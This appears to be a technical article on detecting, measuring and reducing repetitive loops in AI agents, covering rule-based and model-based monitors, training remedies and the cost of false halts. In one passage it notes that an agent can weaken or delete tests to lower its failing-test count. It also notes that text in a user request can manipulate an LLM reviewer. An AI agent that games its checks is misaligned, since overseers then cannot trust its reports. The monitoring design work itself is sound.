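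UI-TARS-72B also scored lower in runs with loops. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, it scored 26.3 in runs without loops and 5.3 in runs with them, on a scale that rewards early success. Hard tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so looping doesn't explain the whole gap. Some runs with loops still succeeded, since their score was above zero, and a guard that halted every run at its first loop would have stopped them.

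A harness can do the same comparison while the agent works, if it can recognise when a state repeats. For a coding agent, a hash of all project files is enough, because undoing an edit restores the old hash. Screens are harder to compare because a clock in the corner can make otherwise identical screenshots differ. *TIDE* treats two screenshots as the same state if an image model rates their similarity at 0.999 or more. With this threshold, a change in the clock doesn't count as a new state, but one corrected digit in a form may not count either.

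The definition of a loop misses the refund searches. Each search is a cycle because it leaves the environment unchanged, but none counts as a loop because each uses a different action. Counting the steps since the last new state would catch them, but it would also flag an agent that reads 50 files before its first edit. When the work is gathering information, the state has to include what the agent has found.

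### Let a cheap rule call in a model

A rule loose enough to catch near-repeats also catches a lot of honest work. The harness can still use such a rule to decide when to consult a model. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, built this for agents that operate a computer with models small enough to run locally. Before executing an action, the harness compares it with the last five. It becomes suspicious in any of these cases:

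- The action is the third of its type aimed at roughly the same spot on the screen (within 80 units).
- It is the third scroll or the third wait.
- It enters the same text or presses the same keys for the third time.
- The model's last two responses were identical, and a recent action had the same type.
- The latest actions repeat a pattern of two to four actions. For this rule the harness looks back over eight actions.

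The agent's own model then receives the task, the current screenshot, the recent actions and the proposed next action, and checks whether that next action would continue a loop without progress. The prompt leaves out which rule fired to avoid biasing the answer. If the model confirms the loop, the run continues, but the harness samples four alternative actions, discards those that match the loop and executes one of the others.

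On 361 OSWorld tasks, *CANDID* raised the success rates of three models by 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points. Only part of this improvement comes from loop detection. *CANDID* also checks whether a model is declaring a task finished too early, and the model with the largest gain used only that check. Qwen3-VL-8B used only the loop recovery. Its success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8% with a limit of 50 steps, and from 33.4% to 35.4% with a limit of 100. On 154 Windows tasks, which Lee and Choi ran once, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 18 with loop recovery and 16 without it.

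Thresholds of four and five repeats did about as well as three. With a threshold of two, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 33.0% of the tasks, barely more than without any guard. Lee and Choi suspect that the guard was interrupting legitimate repetition.

Even at three, the harness sampled alternatives at 26.6% of all steps with Qwen3-VL-30B. It did so in 192 tasks, and the agent went on to solve 34 of them. A harness that halted each run at the first confirmed loop would have stopped all 34 before the agent solved them. Some of these runs may have succeeded because of the recovery, but in eight of them the harness never changed an action. A trip condition this sensitive is tolerable for changing the next click but not for ending a run.

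The UK AI Security Institute does end runs with a rule and a model, but for a much narrower kind of repetition. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let agents submit up to 999 answers to each task. Once an agent has submitted three or more answers in a row with no other action between them, GPT-4o-mini checks after each new answer whether they all mean the same thing, and the run ends if they do. A command between two answers normally restarts the count, since the agent may have learned something from it. For FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the check ignores such commands and compares every answer in the run.

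A simple cap on the number of answers would have hurt performance more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, further attempts raised the success rate by 17.3 points, and it took 12 or 13 answers to get 90% of that gain. The guard lets an agent continue while its answers keep changing. Halting an agent also does little harm here, because the evaluation credits the best answer so far.

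The guard has a loophole, though, because the judge receives all the answers in the stretch. If the first answer differs, the agent could repeat its second answer indefinitely without triggering the guard. Comparing only the latest three answers would fix this. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the judge may recognise equivalent answers better in some subjects, which would make the guard stricter in those subjects.

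### Have a model review the run

When no simple rule fits, the harness can have a model read the run at regular intervals. Gemini CLI does this in addition to its count of identical calls. In early 2026 its reviewer was flagging legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, traced the false alarms to several causes:

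- The reviewer saw only recent turns and not the user's request, so it couldn't know that the user had asked for dozens of similar edits.
- Its instructions used vague wording such as "a decent number of times", and they exempted gradual progress only within a single file.
- Nothing told it to compare arguments, so edits to different files looked like repetition.
- It started at turn 30 and by default checked again every three turns.

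The project merged the fix on 2 March 2026. The reviewer now receives the original request and has to compare file paths, line numbers and content. The instructions allow batch edits, repeated builds and debugging that makes progress. The first check comes at turn 40, the default interval is ten turns, and the shortest interval is now seven turns, up from five.

The new timing alone should prevent many false alarms. At the default intervals, a 100-turn run used to get 24 checks and now gets seven. If each check had an independent 1% chance of flagging a healthy run, the chance of at least one false alarm would fall from 21% to 7%. But an agent that gets stuck at turn 5 without repeating itself exactly now runs until at least turn 40.

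It is unclear how much the fix helped. Its 51 tests check the program around the reviewer but don't measure how often the reviewer is right. An automated code review also found that text in the user's request could now manipulate the reviewer. The developers put tags around the request to mark it as quoted material, but tags can't rule out manipulation.

The code editor Cursor has had the same trouble. In a thread on its forum, *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a user reported that work with Gemini models kept ending in an error about "unrecoverable" looping. Someone replied that this was a known issue and that loop detection can trigger incorrectly during long tasks with many changes.

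The reviewer's criteria also need to distinguish progress from novelty. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to score every turn after the first for stagnation, from 0 to 1. A completely new direction scores 0, and similar queries or nearly identical code raise the score. This measures novelty more than progress, because an agent that moves from one hopeless idea to the next would score 0 every time. It is probably better to have the reviewer name something the latest steps established about the task and quote the observation that supports it.

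### What a reviewer costs

Suppose a reviewer reads the whole history every ten steps. In the worked example on Fable 5.2, the agent starts with s = 5,000 tokens and adds d = 1,000 per step, so the first check reads 15,000 tokens and the second 25,000. Together, m checks read

m·s + 10·d·m(m+1)/2 tokens.

A run of 200 steps has 20 checks, which read 2.2 million tokens in total. That is about a tenth of what the agent reads, but the agent gets nearly all of its input from the cache, at a lower price. At the normal price, the reviewer costs $17.60, more than twice as much as the agent.

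| What the reviewer reads | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| whole history, no caching | $17.60 | $104.00 |
| whole history, its own cache entry | $2.45 | $7.55 |
| whole history, the agent's cache entry | $0.44 | $2.60 |
| initial context and last 20 steps, no caching | $3.92 | $9.92 |
| *the agent itself, with output* | *$7.78* | *$34.39* |

If the reviewer writes a 200-token verdict at each check, the verdicts add $0.16 to the cost of a 200-step run and $0.40 to that of a 500-step run. To use the agent's cache entry, the harness sends the agent's prompt unchanged and adds the review question at the end. The reviewer then has to be the same model with the same instructions and tools, so it may share the agent's mistaken view of the task. A separate reviewer can keep its own cache entry if the checks are less than five minutes apart. If the reviewer reads only the last 20 steps, the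 cost stays proportional to the length of the run, but the reviewer can't see a full cycle of more than 20 steps.

The reviewer is worth running only if agents get stuck often enough. If an agent stalls at step 100 and would otherwise run to a limit of 200, the last 100 steps waste $4.87. A reviewer that shares the agent's cache entry costs $0.60 for a full run, including its verdicts, so it pays for itself if it prevents that waste in at least one run in eight. Without caching, the reviewer would cost more than it saved even if every run stalled. These figures leave out the cost of false halts.

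### Watch the agent's own signals

An agent's choices become more predictable long before it starts to loop, according to Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*. They measure this with entropy, which they calculate from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p·log₂ p

The entropy is 1 bit if the model gives two options equal chances, and 0.08 bits if it gives one of them 99%. The method uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the entropy of the agent's most recent actions with values from runs without loops. The test ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower. The difference appeared tens to hundreds of turns before the agent began to repeat itself.

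That leaves time to intervene. Duan and colleagues tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random, and replacing the history with a summary. Both reduced looping, but most of the loops remained. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the share of runs with loops fell from 13.7% to 8.2% with the higher temperature and to 9.6% with summaries. For the smaller Klear-8B-SFT, it fell from 26.7% to 22.9% with the higher temperature and to 24.5% with summaries. Summaries harmed the accuracy of strong models less than the higher temperature did.

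*TIDE* also found lower entropy in looping steps than in others. But entropy is low too when an agent is making progress on a repetitive task, such as adding a header to dozens of files. An alarm based on entropy therefore needs a baseline from successful runs of the same kind of task. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

Operators who run the model themselves can also monitor its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on these activations that could predict from the first round whether a run would eventually fail. The harness applies a classifier in each of several early rounds and stops runs that are predicted to fail. The operator chooses what share of the runs that would succeed must pass all the checks. With a target of 90%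 and four equally strict, independent checks, each check must let through about 97.4% of the would-be successful runs that reach it, because 0.974⁴ ≈ 0.90. At that target, the guard may still stop one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded, which is acceptable only where runs are cheap to repeat.

It is simpler to let the agent give up. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, tested two ways of doing this. One was an instruction to write "EXIT" when the task was complete or further progress was unlikely. The other was a separate call to the same model after every step, with a yes-or-no question about whether to stop. In a combined version, the agent had to confirm the separate check's verdict. These are the results for 134 simulated household tasks with a limit of 40 steps:

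| Model | Way to exit | Tasks solved | Average steps | Steps per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 76.1% | 19.0 | 25.0 |
| | instruction | 61.2% | 13.8 | 22.5 |
| | separate check | 70.2% | 13.4 | 19.1 |
| | both | 80.6% | 17.0 | 21.1 |
| Mistral 24B | none | 58.2% | 25.9 | 44.5 |
| | instruction | 31.3% | 17.4 | 55.6 |
| | separate check | 57.5% | 20.5 | 35.7 |
| | both | 57.5% | 25.7 | 44.7 |

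The instruction nearly halved Mistral's success rate and made each solved task more expensive, although Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor. The separate check worked much better for Mistral here, saving a fifth of the steps with almost no loss in success rate. But in a grid world called BabyAI, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's average run from 27.1 steps to 6.6 and its success rate from 41.1% to 16.1%. The wording of the question also matters. Llama 3.1 70B gave up so readily under strict criteria that the researchers wrote a milder version for it.

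Newer models seem to predict more accurately whether they will finish a task. In *BAGEN* (2026), the agent estimates at every turn whether it can still finish within its budget, and the run ends when it predicts that it can't. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most and had the highest rate of false halts, 6.6%. Claude Opus saved 28%, with 2.2% false halts.

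Whether that is a good trade depends on what a success is worth. Suppose 50 of 100 runs fail and each failure costs $10. The rule then saves $140 to $320 but loses 1.6 to 4.2 successes. The operator saves $33 per lost success at worst and $200 at best. Neither amount is enough to justify losing a bug fix that would take an engineer a day.

### Measure progress on the task itself

Some tasks have a built-in measure of progress. For a research agent, it can be the number of documents it hasn't seen before. The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) lets the agent continue while its searches keep returning new documents. If the share of new documents drops for several rounds, the controller intervenes, for example with a prompt to think critically about the search. It stops the run once the search is exhausted, but if parts of the question are still open, it tends to intervene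 rather than stop the run. This controller would catch the reworded refund searches, because the second and third return nothing new.

New documents can be irrelevant, so the controller also compares the agent's queries with the original question and intervenes if they have drifted too far from it. A lack of new documents doesn't always mean a lack of progress, either. An agent may have found the three sources it needs and be working out why they disagree, which may be the most valuable part of the job.

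For agents that revise a text, the harness can measure how much the meaning changes from one draft to the next. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) stops the run after two successive changes below 0.06 on its scale of semantic distance. In one example, a writer and a reviewer worked on whether cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the run stopped at the fourth draft instead of the sixth. Between the third and fourth drafts the text grew from 110 words to 162, but its meaning barely changed. A test for exact repeats would have missed this. However, a draft may stop changing and still be wrong, and stopping early can miss a slightly better draft. In this example, one later draft had a quality score of 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the draft at which the run stopped.

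*AdaPlanBench* (2026), a benchmark, has the strictest rule. Its agent proposes plans and discovers hidden constraints when a plan violates one. The benchmark ends the run as a failure after two consecutive turns in which the agent neither discovers a new constraint nor proposes a valid plan. This is reasonable when the program has a complete list of constraints and can check immediately whether the agent has found another, but ordinary work has no such list.

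Programming has tests, and the obvious measure is how many still fail. A guard could trip when the lowest count so far hasn't improved for, say, 50 steps. Several things can mislead it:

- A large restructuring may raise the count from 3 to 40 before it reaches 0, so the best count stays at 3 for most of a healthy run.
- An agent can lower the count by deleting or weakening a test. The harness should therefore run its own copy of the tests, which the agent can't edit.
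- Tests that fail only occasionally can produce a new best count by luck and restart the clock.

Long investigations are the hardest case. Suppose an agent is looking for a bug that makes one test fail about once in a hundred attempts. It spends 80 steps adding log messages, rerunning the test and ruling out causes, and then fixes the bug with a two-line change. Until the fix, the number of failing tests hasn't changed and the project's files are nearly the same as at the start. The 50-step rule would have stopped the run 30 steps too early.

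The guard could instead trip only when the test count has stalled and the agent has also stopped seeing new results. It would then let this run continue, because every experiment produces new log output. The harness could also keep a list of the causes the agent has ruled out, with the observation that excludes each one, and have a reviewer check the latest entries. Neither measure shows whether the bug is among the remaining causes. Only a ceiling will stop an agent that has misunderstood the problem but keeps getting new results from new experiments.

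## Measure how often the agent repeats itself and reduce it

A detector acts only after an agent has started repeating itself. To prevent repetition, an engineer has to know how often it happens and what causes it. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured both and then trained models to repeat themselves less. The loops they studied come from the model's choices, so scanning the program's code, as Hou and colleagues did, would not find them.

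### Count the exact repeats

Chen and colleagues call an action looping if it repeats an earlier call and returns the same observation, even if other steps come between the two. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action, so a single repeat is enough, whereas the OpenHands detector requires four.

The researchers ran most of their tests in CodeGym, which turns programming puzzles into small environments that an agent explores through tools. In one task, the agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, gets the position 3,0 and should then mark that server as visited. In one run it searched three times without marking anything, so it got 3,0 every time.

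The main agent was Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The researchers tested it on 300 tasks kept out of training and allowed it at most 30 turns per task. When the history passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the same model summarised everything in between.

An engineer can calculate any agent's loop rate from its logs, but the figure depends on how long the runs are. If every step had a 1% chance of being a repeat, 26% of 30-step runs and 87% of 200-step runs would contain at least one. The share of steps that are looping actions allows a fairer comparison, though it can also grow during a run. For Qwen3-8B with its full history, it rose from 2.3% in the first five steps to 13.9% in steps 16 to 20.

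### How often models loop

Most of the models looped more when the harness summarised their history. The failure rates in the table are for runs with summaries.

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summaries | Failure rate, looping runs | Failure rate, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% | not given | not given |
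| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% | not given | not given |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 47.6% | 11.7% |

Because the Gemini models had shorter runs, the harness summarised their history at 1,400 tokens, but many runs still ended before that point. On the 139 tasks where the history was summarised, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. Unlike the other models, Llama was almost unaffected by summaries.

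More frequent compression made Qwen3-8B loop more. Its loop rate rose from 51.0% when the harness summarised at 8,192 tokens to 64.7% at 2,048 tokens. At the standard threshold, about a quarter of its actions were looping actions, compared with 6.6% when it had the full history.

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed four times as often in looping runs as in other runs. But more than half of its looping runs succeeded, so a guard that halted it at the first exact repeat would have stopped about 54 runs that went on to succeed and 49 that failed.

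### What an agent does after a summary

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the steps an agent takes right after its history is compressed. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as a payment service. At 590 points where the harness had compressed the history, they restored the state of the apps and let the model MiniMax-M3 continue for up to five actions. Some continuations started from the summary and others from the history as it was before that compression.

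With the summary, the agent made about 11 more errors and repeated about three more earlier calls per 100 first actions. The difference in repeated calls grew at the second action. The apps still held all the information, so the agent could look up whatever the summary left out, but this took extra steps.

A summary can also keep an agent working after it has finished its task. Min and colleagues sampled the agent's next action at the point where a run was about to end. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the run in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when the harness had dropped the oldest messages. But dropping messages isn't a good general solution. At the tightest limit, the agent solved only 42.2% of the tasks that way, compared with 72.8% with summaries. In CodeGym, dropping messages raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 65.3%.

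Most compressions do little harm. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later study, tested the newer model GPT-5.6 Luna. For each of 197 compressions, it compared nine continuations with the compression and nine without it. 151 compressions made the rest of the run longer on average, but only 12 added more than five steps. Eleven cut the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

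After the researchers used the harmful cases to rewrite the summary instructions, success on AppWorld rose from 78.6% to 84.7%, about the same as without compression (84.1%). The agent still needed 16.6 steps per task instead of 12.1, and it used about as many tokens in total as without compression. An engineer should therefore check that compression saves money on the agent's actual tasks, especially if they are short.

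### Why a list of past actions doesn't stop the loops

Chen and colleagues had mixed results when they made summaries record the agent's past actions more explicitly. The standard instructions in CodeGym already asked the model to keep executed actions and their results, and Qwen3-8B's loop rate with those summaries was 57.3%. The rate was lower with a trace of every call (52.0%) or a warning about past actions (54.0%), but higher with a ledger of actions it had tried (62.7%).

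Keeping the latest call in the agent's history made the agent much less likely to repeat it. The researchers rebuilt 300 histories, each ending just before one of the agent's decisions, in two versions: one with the latest completed call and its observation, and one without them. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and in 48.8% without it.

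But a small risk at every step adds up. If each of 12 steps had an independent 3.3% chance of being a repeat, a third of runs would contain at least one. This is close to the 29.0% that Qwen3-8B reached with its full history, in runs that averaged 12 steps. The record also becomes less effective as the run goes on. In another test, at points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 4.9% of samples when the history ended right after the first call, and in 16.5% when the history included everything up to the loop.

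A better summary can prevent only some of the loops, because in 25.2% of runs under compression, the agent repeated a call whose full text was still in its context. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had summarised.

A very small model can become more likely to repeat a call once that call is in its history. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model chose from the same four calls before and after the harness recorded that one of them had failed. On average, the probability of choosing the failed call rose from 6% to 54%. About 83% of the effect came from having the text of the call in the history, and the error message made little difference.

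The two results concern different situations, so they don't necessarily conflict. Gumaan chose which failing calls to put in the history, and the models had rarely favoured those calls before seeing them there. Chen and colleagues studied calls that the agent had already chosen once and was likely to choose again. Of the methods Gumaan tested, deleting a failed attempt caused the most repetition, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Chen and colleagues found that rewording the record didn't help Qwen3-8B in this way, so replacing the call may help only very small models.

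### Similar calls are a poor sign of trouble

Chen and colleagues counted several kinds of repetition in Qwen3-8B's runs with the full history and used odds ratios to measure how strongly each was associated with failure. The odds of failure are the number of failed runs divided by the number of successful ones. An odds ratio of 2 means these odds are twice as high in runs with that kind of repetition as in runs without it.

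| Kind of repetition | Share of runs | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same call, same observation | 28.6% | 1.62 |
| Same call, new observation | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| Near-duplicate: same tool, different arguments, with the same observation or only a small edit to the arguments | 75.7% | 0.68 |
| Different call, observation already in the context | 52.3% | 0.69 |
| Arguments that switch from A to B and back | 3.3% | 3.10 |

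About 68% of all these runs failed, so an odds ratio of 1.62 means that about 75% of runs with an exact repeat failed, compared with 65% of runs without one. Runs with a near-duplicate failed less often than runs without one (about 66% compared with 74%). A guard that halted the agent at its first near-duplicate would have stopped three quarters of all runs, and it would have been slightly worse than random selection at picking out the runs that failed.

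This makes sense, because an agent that explores a grid or narrows down a search makes many calls that differ in one argument. Compression made exact repeats 3.8 times as common per action but near-duplicates about a quarter less common.

The odds ratios can't separate useful repeats from useless ones. A repeated call that returns a new observation has a higher ratio than an exact repeat, even though it includes sensible behaviour such as rerunning the tests after an edit. This is probably because agents recheck things more often on long, difficult tasks. The highest ratio, for switching arguments, is based on only about 30 runs.

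*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) reports similar trouble with bug fixes in real software. The first detectors looked for repeated sequences of tool names and couldn't distinguish ordinary editing and testing from a loop. Another detector compared stretches of the run by features such as the arguments, the length of the output and whether there was an error. The researchers checked its 11 alarms in two runs of one task by hand and found 8 justified. That accuracy may be good enough to send the agent a reminder or call in a reviewer, but not to end a run.

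### Block, remind or train

Chen and colleagues compared several remedies for Qwen3-8B with summaries. Most of the results with a remedy come from a single run through the 300 tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

| Remedy | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 | 23,900 |
| Refuse duplicate calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.71 | 24,900 |
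| Have the model criticise itself when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.62 | 24,100 |
| Remind the model when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 | 23,200 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.08 | 21,600 |
| Train on the agent's own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 | 12,700 |
| Train and refuse duplicates | 1.3% | 27.7% | 4.84 | 12,800 |

The duplicate blocker refuses any call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. The 5.7% loop rate with the blocker counts only calls the harness executed. The agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The blocker saved no tokens because the model has to write each call before the harness can refuse it.

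A blocker is still useful if the calls are expensive or dangerous. For example, it would have stopped the accounting agent from paying twice for an identical call. But it can return outdated results. An agent that reruns its tests after an edit would get the old failures back, so the blocker needs the same exceptions for tests and polling as a repetition detector.

The loop rate is an unfair measure of the three remedies that are applied only once the agent is stuck, because the run already contains a repeat by then. But self-criticism and reminders hardly reduced the number of steps either. Ending the run saved about two steps per task but lowered the success rate by 3.4 percentage points.

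Reminders seem to have more effect on larger models. Yang and colleagues tested reminders and more detailed help in 1,350 runs on 90 bug fixes. When an alarm correctly flagged a longer unproductive stretch, the agent made a real change of course 61.6% to 90.9% of the time, depending on the model and the form of help. The number of bugs it fixed stayed about the same, so changing course often didn't lead to a solution. Reminders can also hinder an agent. In an earlier test, an agent lacked the testing program pytest. Without reminders it installed the program, but with them it first tried to write replacement code.

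Training was the only remedy in the comparison that greatly reduced both repeated calls and attempts to repeat a call. The trained agent tried to repeat a call in 13.6% of tasks and needed about a third as many steps. The token figures count each part of a run only once, but a harness resends the history at every step, so the saving on an actual bill would probably be larger.

### How the training works

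The method, DeLoop, takes its training examples from the agent's own runs. Each example has three parts:

- the history just before a looping action
- the looping action, which the model should learn to avoid
- the first later action in the same run that is neither a looping action nor the same call, which the model should learn to prefer

In the server example, the model learns to prefer marking the server as visited over repeating the search. If the agent never leaves the loop, there is no example to learn from. Nobody has to judge whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 examples came from runs that failed.

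The model then learns by direct preference optimization, a standard method for training on pairs of better and worse responses. For each pair, the training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(β · (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)).

Here Δ⁺ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred action since training began, and Δ⁻ is the same change for the looping action. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. Before training, both changes are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

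In one training run, the average log-probability fell from −40.6 to −132.6 for the looping actions and from −44.0 to −51.1 for the preferred actions. A pair with these changes (Δ⁻ = −92.0 and Δ⁺ = −7.1) has a loss of about 0.014. The training therefore works mainly by making the looping action extremely unlikely. The preferred action also becomes less likely, but by a smaller amount.

The preferred action still matters. When the researchers replaced it with a random action from the same history, the loop rate fell only to 41.9%. Training the model to imitate the preferred actions, without showing it what to avoid, left the rate at 37.7%.

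An agent can also avoid loops by taking fewer actions. Suppose that after a compression it can't tell new actions from old ones, so every action has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat. If it makes at most ε looping actions per task on average, it can take at most ε/δ actions on average after the compression. With δ = 20% and ε = 0.5, that is 2.5 actions. Something like this happened when the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. The loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of the tasks. Engineers who train agents this way should track the success rate as well as the loop rate.

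With the standard settings, the agent also finished sooner, but this doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the share of looping actions within steps 6 to 10 also fell, from 22.3% to 4.1%. On the 164 tasks where the trained agent answered fastest, both agents solved 30.1% of runs, but the trained agent took an average of 2.7 steps and the untrained agent took 13.0.

### Fewer loops don't always mean more solved tasks

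Looping runs fail more often, perhaps partly because hard tasks lead to both loops and failure. Qwen3-8B's looping runs had 10.5 more actions than its other runs, but only 6.5 of those extra actions were looping actions, so the runs would have been about four actions longer even without the repeats.

The training results allow a rough check of whether loops cause failures. If loops caused the whole difference in failure rates, reducing them should raise the success rate by that difference times the drop in the loop rate. For Qwen3-8B this gives 0.172 × 51.2 = 8.8 percentage points, but success rose by only 0.8. For Qwen3-14B it gives 0.231 × 30.6 = 7.1 points, and success rose by 7.2. Loops may therefore lower the larger model's success rate, while the smaller model may often fail for other reasons. Training changes more than the number of loops, so this is only weak evidence about cause.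 Qwen3-32B also improved, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found a link between loops and failure in a different kind of task. A robot has to open a lockbox with four moving parts, some of which block others, and a language model decides which part to move next. They counted a loop when a sequence of at least three actions occurred twice in the same attempt, even if the observations differed. In a simulated version with GPT-4o, the share of attempts with loops correlated with the success rate at −0.69. Part of this correlation arises because a successful attempt ends early, which leaves less time for repetition.

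The researchers then gave the model false information about the results of its actions. When they reversed each result with a 40% probability, the success rate was 2.85 times the original 23.3%, and loops were about 26% less common. With accurate information, an agent that pushes a blocked part sees the same state again and has no new reason to try something else, but a false report breaks this pattern.

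This is poorly suited to practical work, where an agent needs to know whether a payment went through. Success fell again with more noise. The results also come from only 30 attempts per noise level, all on one puzzle. Other kinds of randomness don't reliably prevent loops either. In CodeGym, a higher temperature raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 63.3%, although the model also solved more tasks (29.3%).

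### Will the results apply to larger agents?

Chen and colleagues trained small models and ran them for at most 30 turns. Their harness also compressed the history at a few thousand tokens, while GPT-6 Astra can read more than a million. Loops may be much rarer in stronger models. In Yang and colleagues' first test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row only three times in 30 bug fixes, and each time it moved on at the next step.

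The benefits of training also varied between environments. Training Qwen3-8B on additional examples from other tasks halved its loop rate in ALFWorld, a simulated household, from 55.2% to 27.6%. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, the loop rate fell only from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the share of solved tasks dropped from 3.5% to 1.5%.

Training also requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers this kind of training. With a closed model, the operator can still log exact repeats and check whether they become more common after each compression. If they do, the operator can improve the summary instructions or compress less often.

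## Set limits that long legitimate tasks do not hit

An exact repeat or a stalled test count makes success less likely, but many runs recover. Whether to stop a run depends on what it could still achieve and at what cost.

### When stopping is worthwhile

Let p be the chance that a run succeeds if it continues, V the value of a success, and C the expected cost of the remaining steps. The operator should stop the run when

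p·V < C.

Suppose a bug fix is worth $50 and the agent would probably spend another $5. The run should continue as long as its chance of success is above 10%. Money already spent doesn't change this threshold, though an expensive run without results may well have a lower chance of success.

If the agent already has a usable result, only the improvement counts. The operator should stop when (p − p₀)·V < C, where p₀ is the chance that the current version is correct. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Done, But Still Working*. They estimated both chances from simple features such as the step number and the latest test result, and took the remaining cost from earlier runs at the same stage. The method missed their targets, which included beating the best simple rule. The formula's inputs are hard to estimate.

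The basic rule can also stop a run just before an informative step. Suppose a fix is worth $50 and the chance of success is only 5%, so finishing the run is worth $2.50 on average and costs $5. But for the first $0.50, the agent can run a test that shows whether its idea works. If the test fails, the operator stops the run. If it passes, the agent spends the other $4.50 and delivers the fix. Running the test first gains 0.05 × ($50 − $4.50) − $0.50 = $1.78 on average.

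The most direct way to measure p is to restart the agent many times from the same point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for 107 failed programming runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. This method is too expensive for a live guard, and even with 20 restarts, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. They also asked four frontier models where each run had first gone wrong. In 66% of the answers, the agent's chance of success had not dropped at the step the model named. The two newest models also found mistakes in successful runs, one in 8 of 10 and the other in all 10, so a guard that halted a run at the first mistake would have stopped almost all of them.

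Restarting a run is seldom a better use of money than letting it continue. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), the harness stopped some coding runs after 20,000 tokens and gave a new run the rest of a 75,000-token budget. Letting the original runs continue solved more tasks at lower cost in all 56 comparisons, and in 55 of 56 when the budget was 100,000 tokens. The new runs mostly ran out of tokens before finishing.

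### False halts add up

A guard that checks a run repeatedly has many chances to be wrong. If each check wrongly stops a healthy run with probability f, and the errors are independent, the share of healthy runs it stops after n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Error rate per check | 40 checks | 200 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
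| 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

A guard that wrongly fires on 0.1% of checks may seem fine on 40-step tasks but stop most healthy 1,000-step runs. To stop only 1% of those runs, it can make just one error per 100,000 checks.

In practice, a guard's errors cluster in certain kinds of task. An agent that polls a slow job may trigger the guard repeatedly, while most other agents never do. The guard then stops fewer runs than the formula predicts, but it stops the same kind of task every time, so retrying doesn't help.

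Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false halts. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is one in a million, or about 0.1% over 1,000 checks. But neighbouring checks usually read much of the same history, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The monitor for coding agents in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reads the last eight steps, so two successive checks share seven of them.

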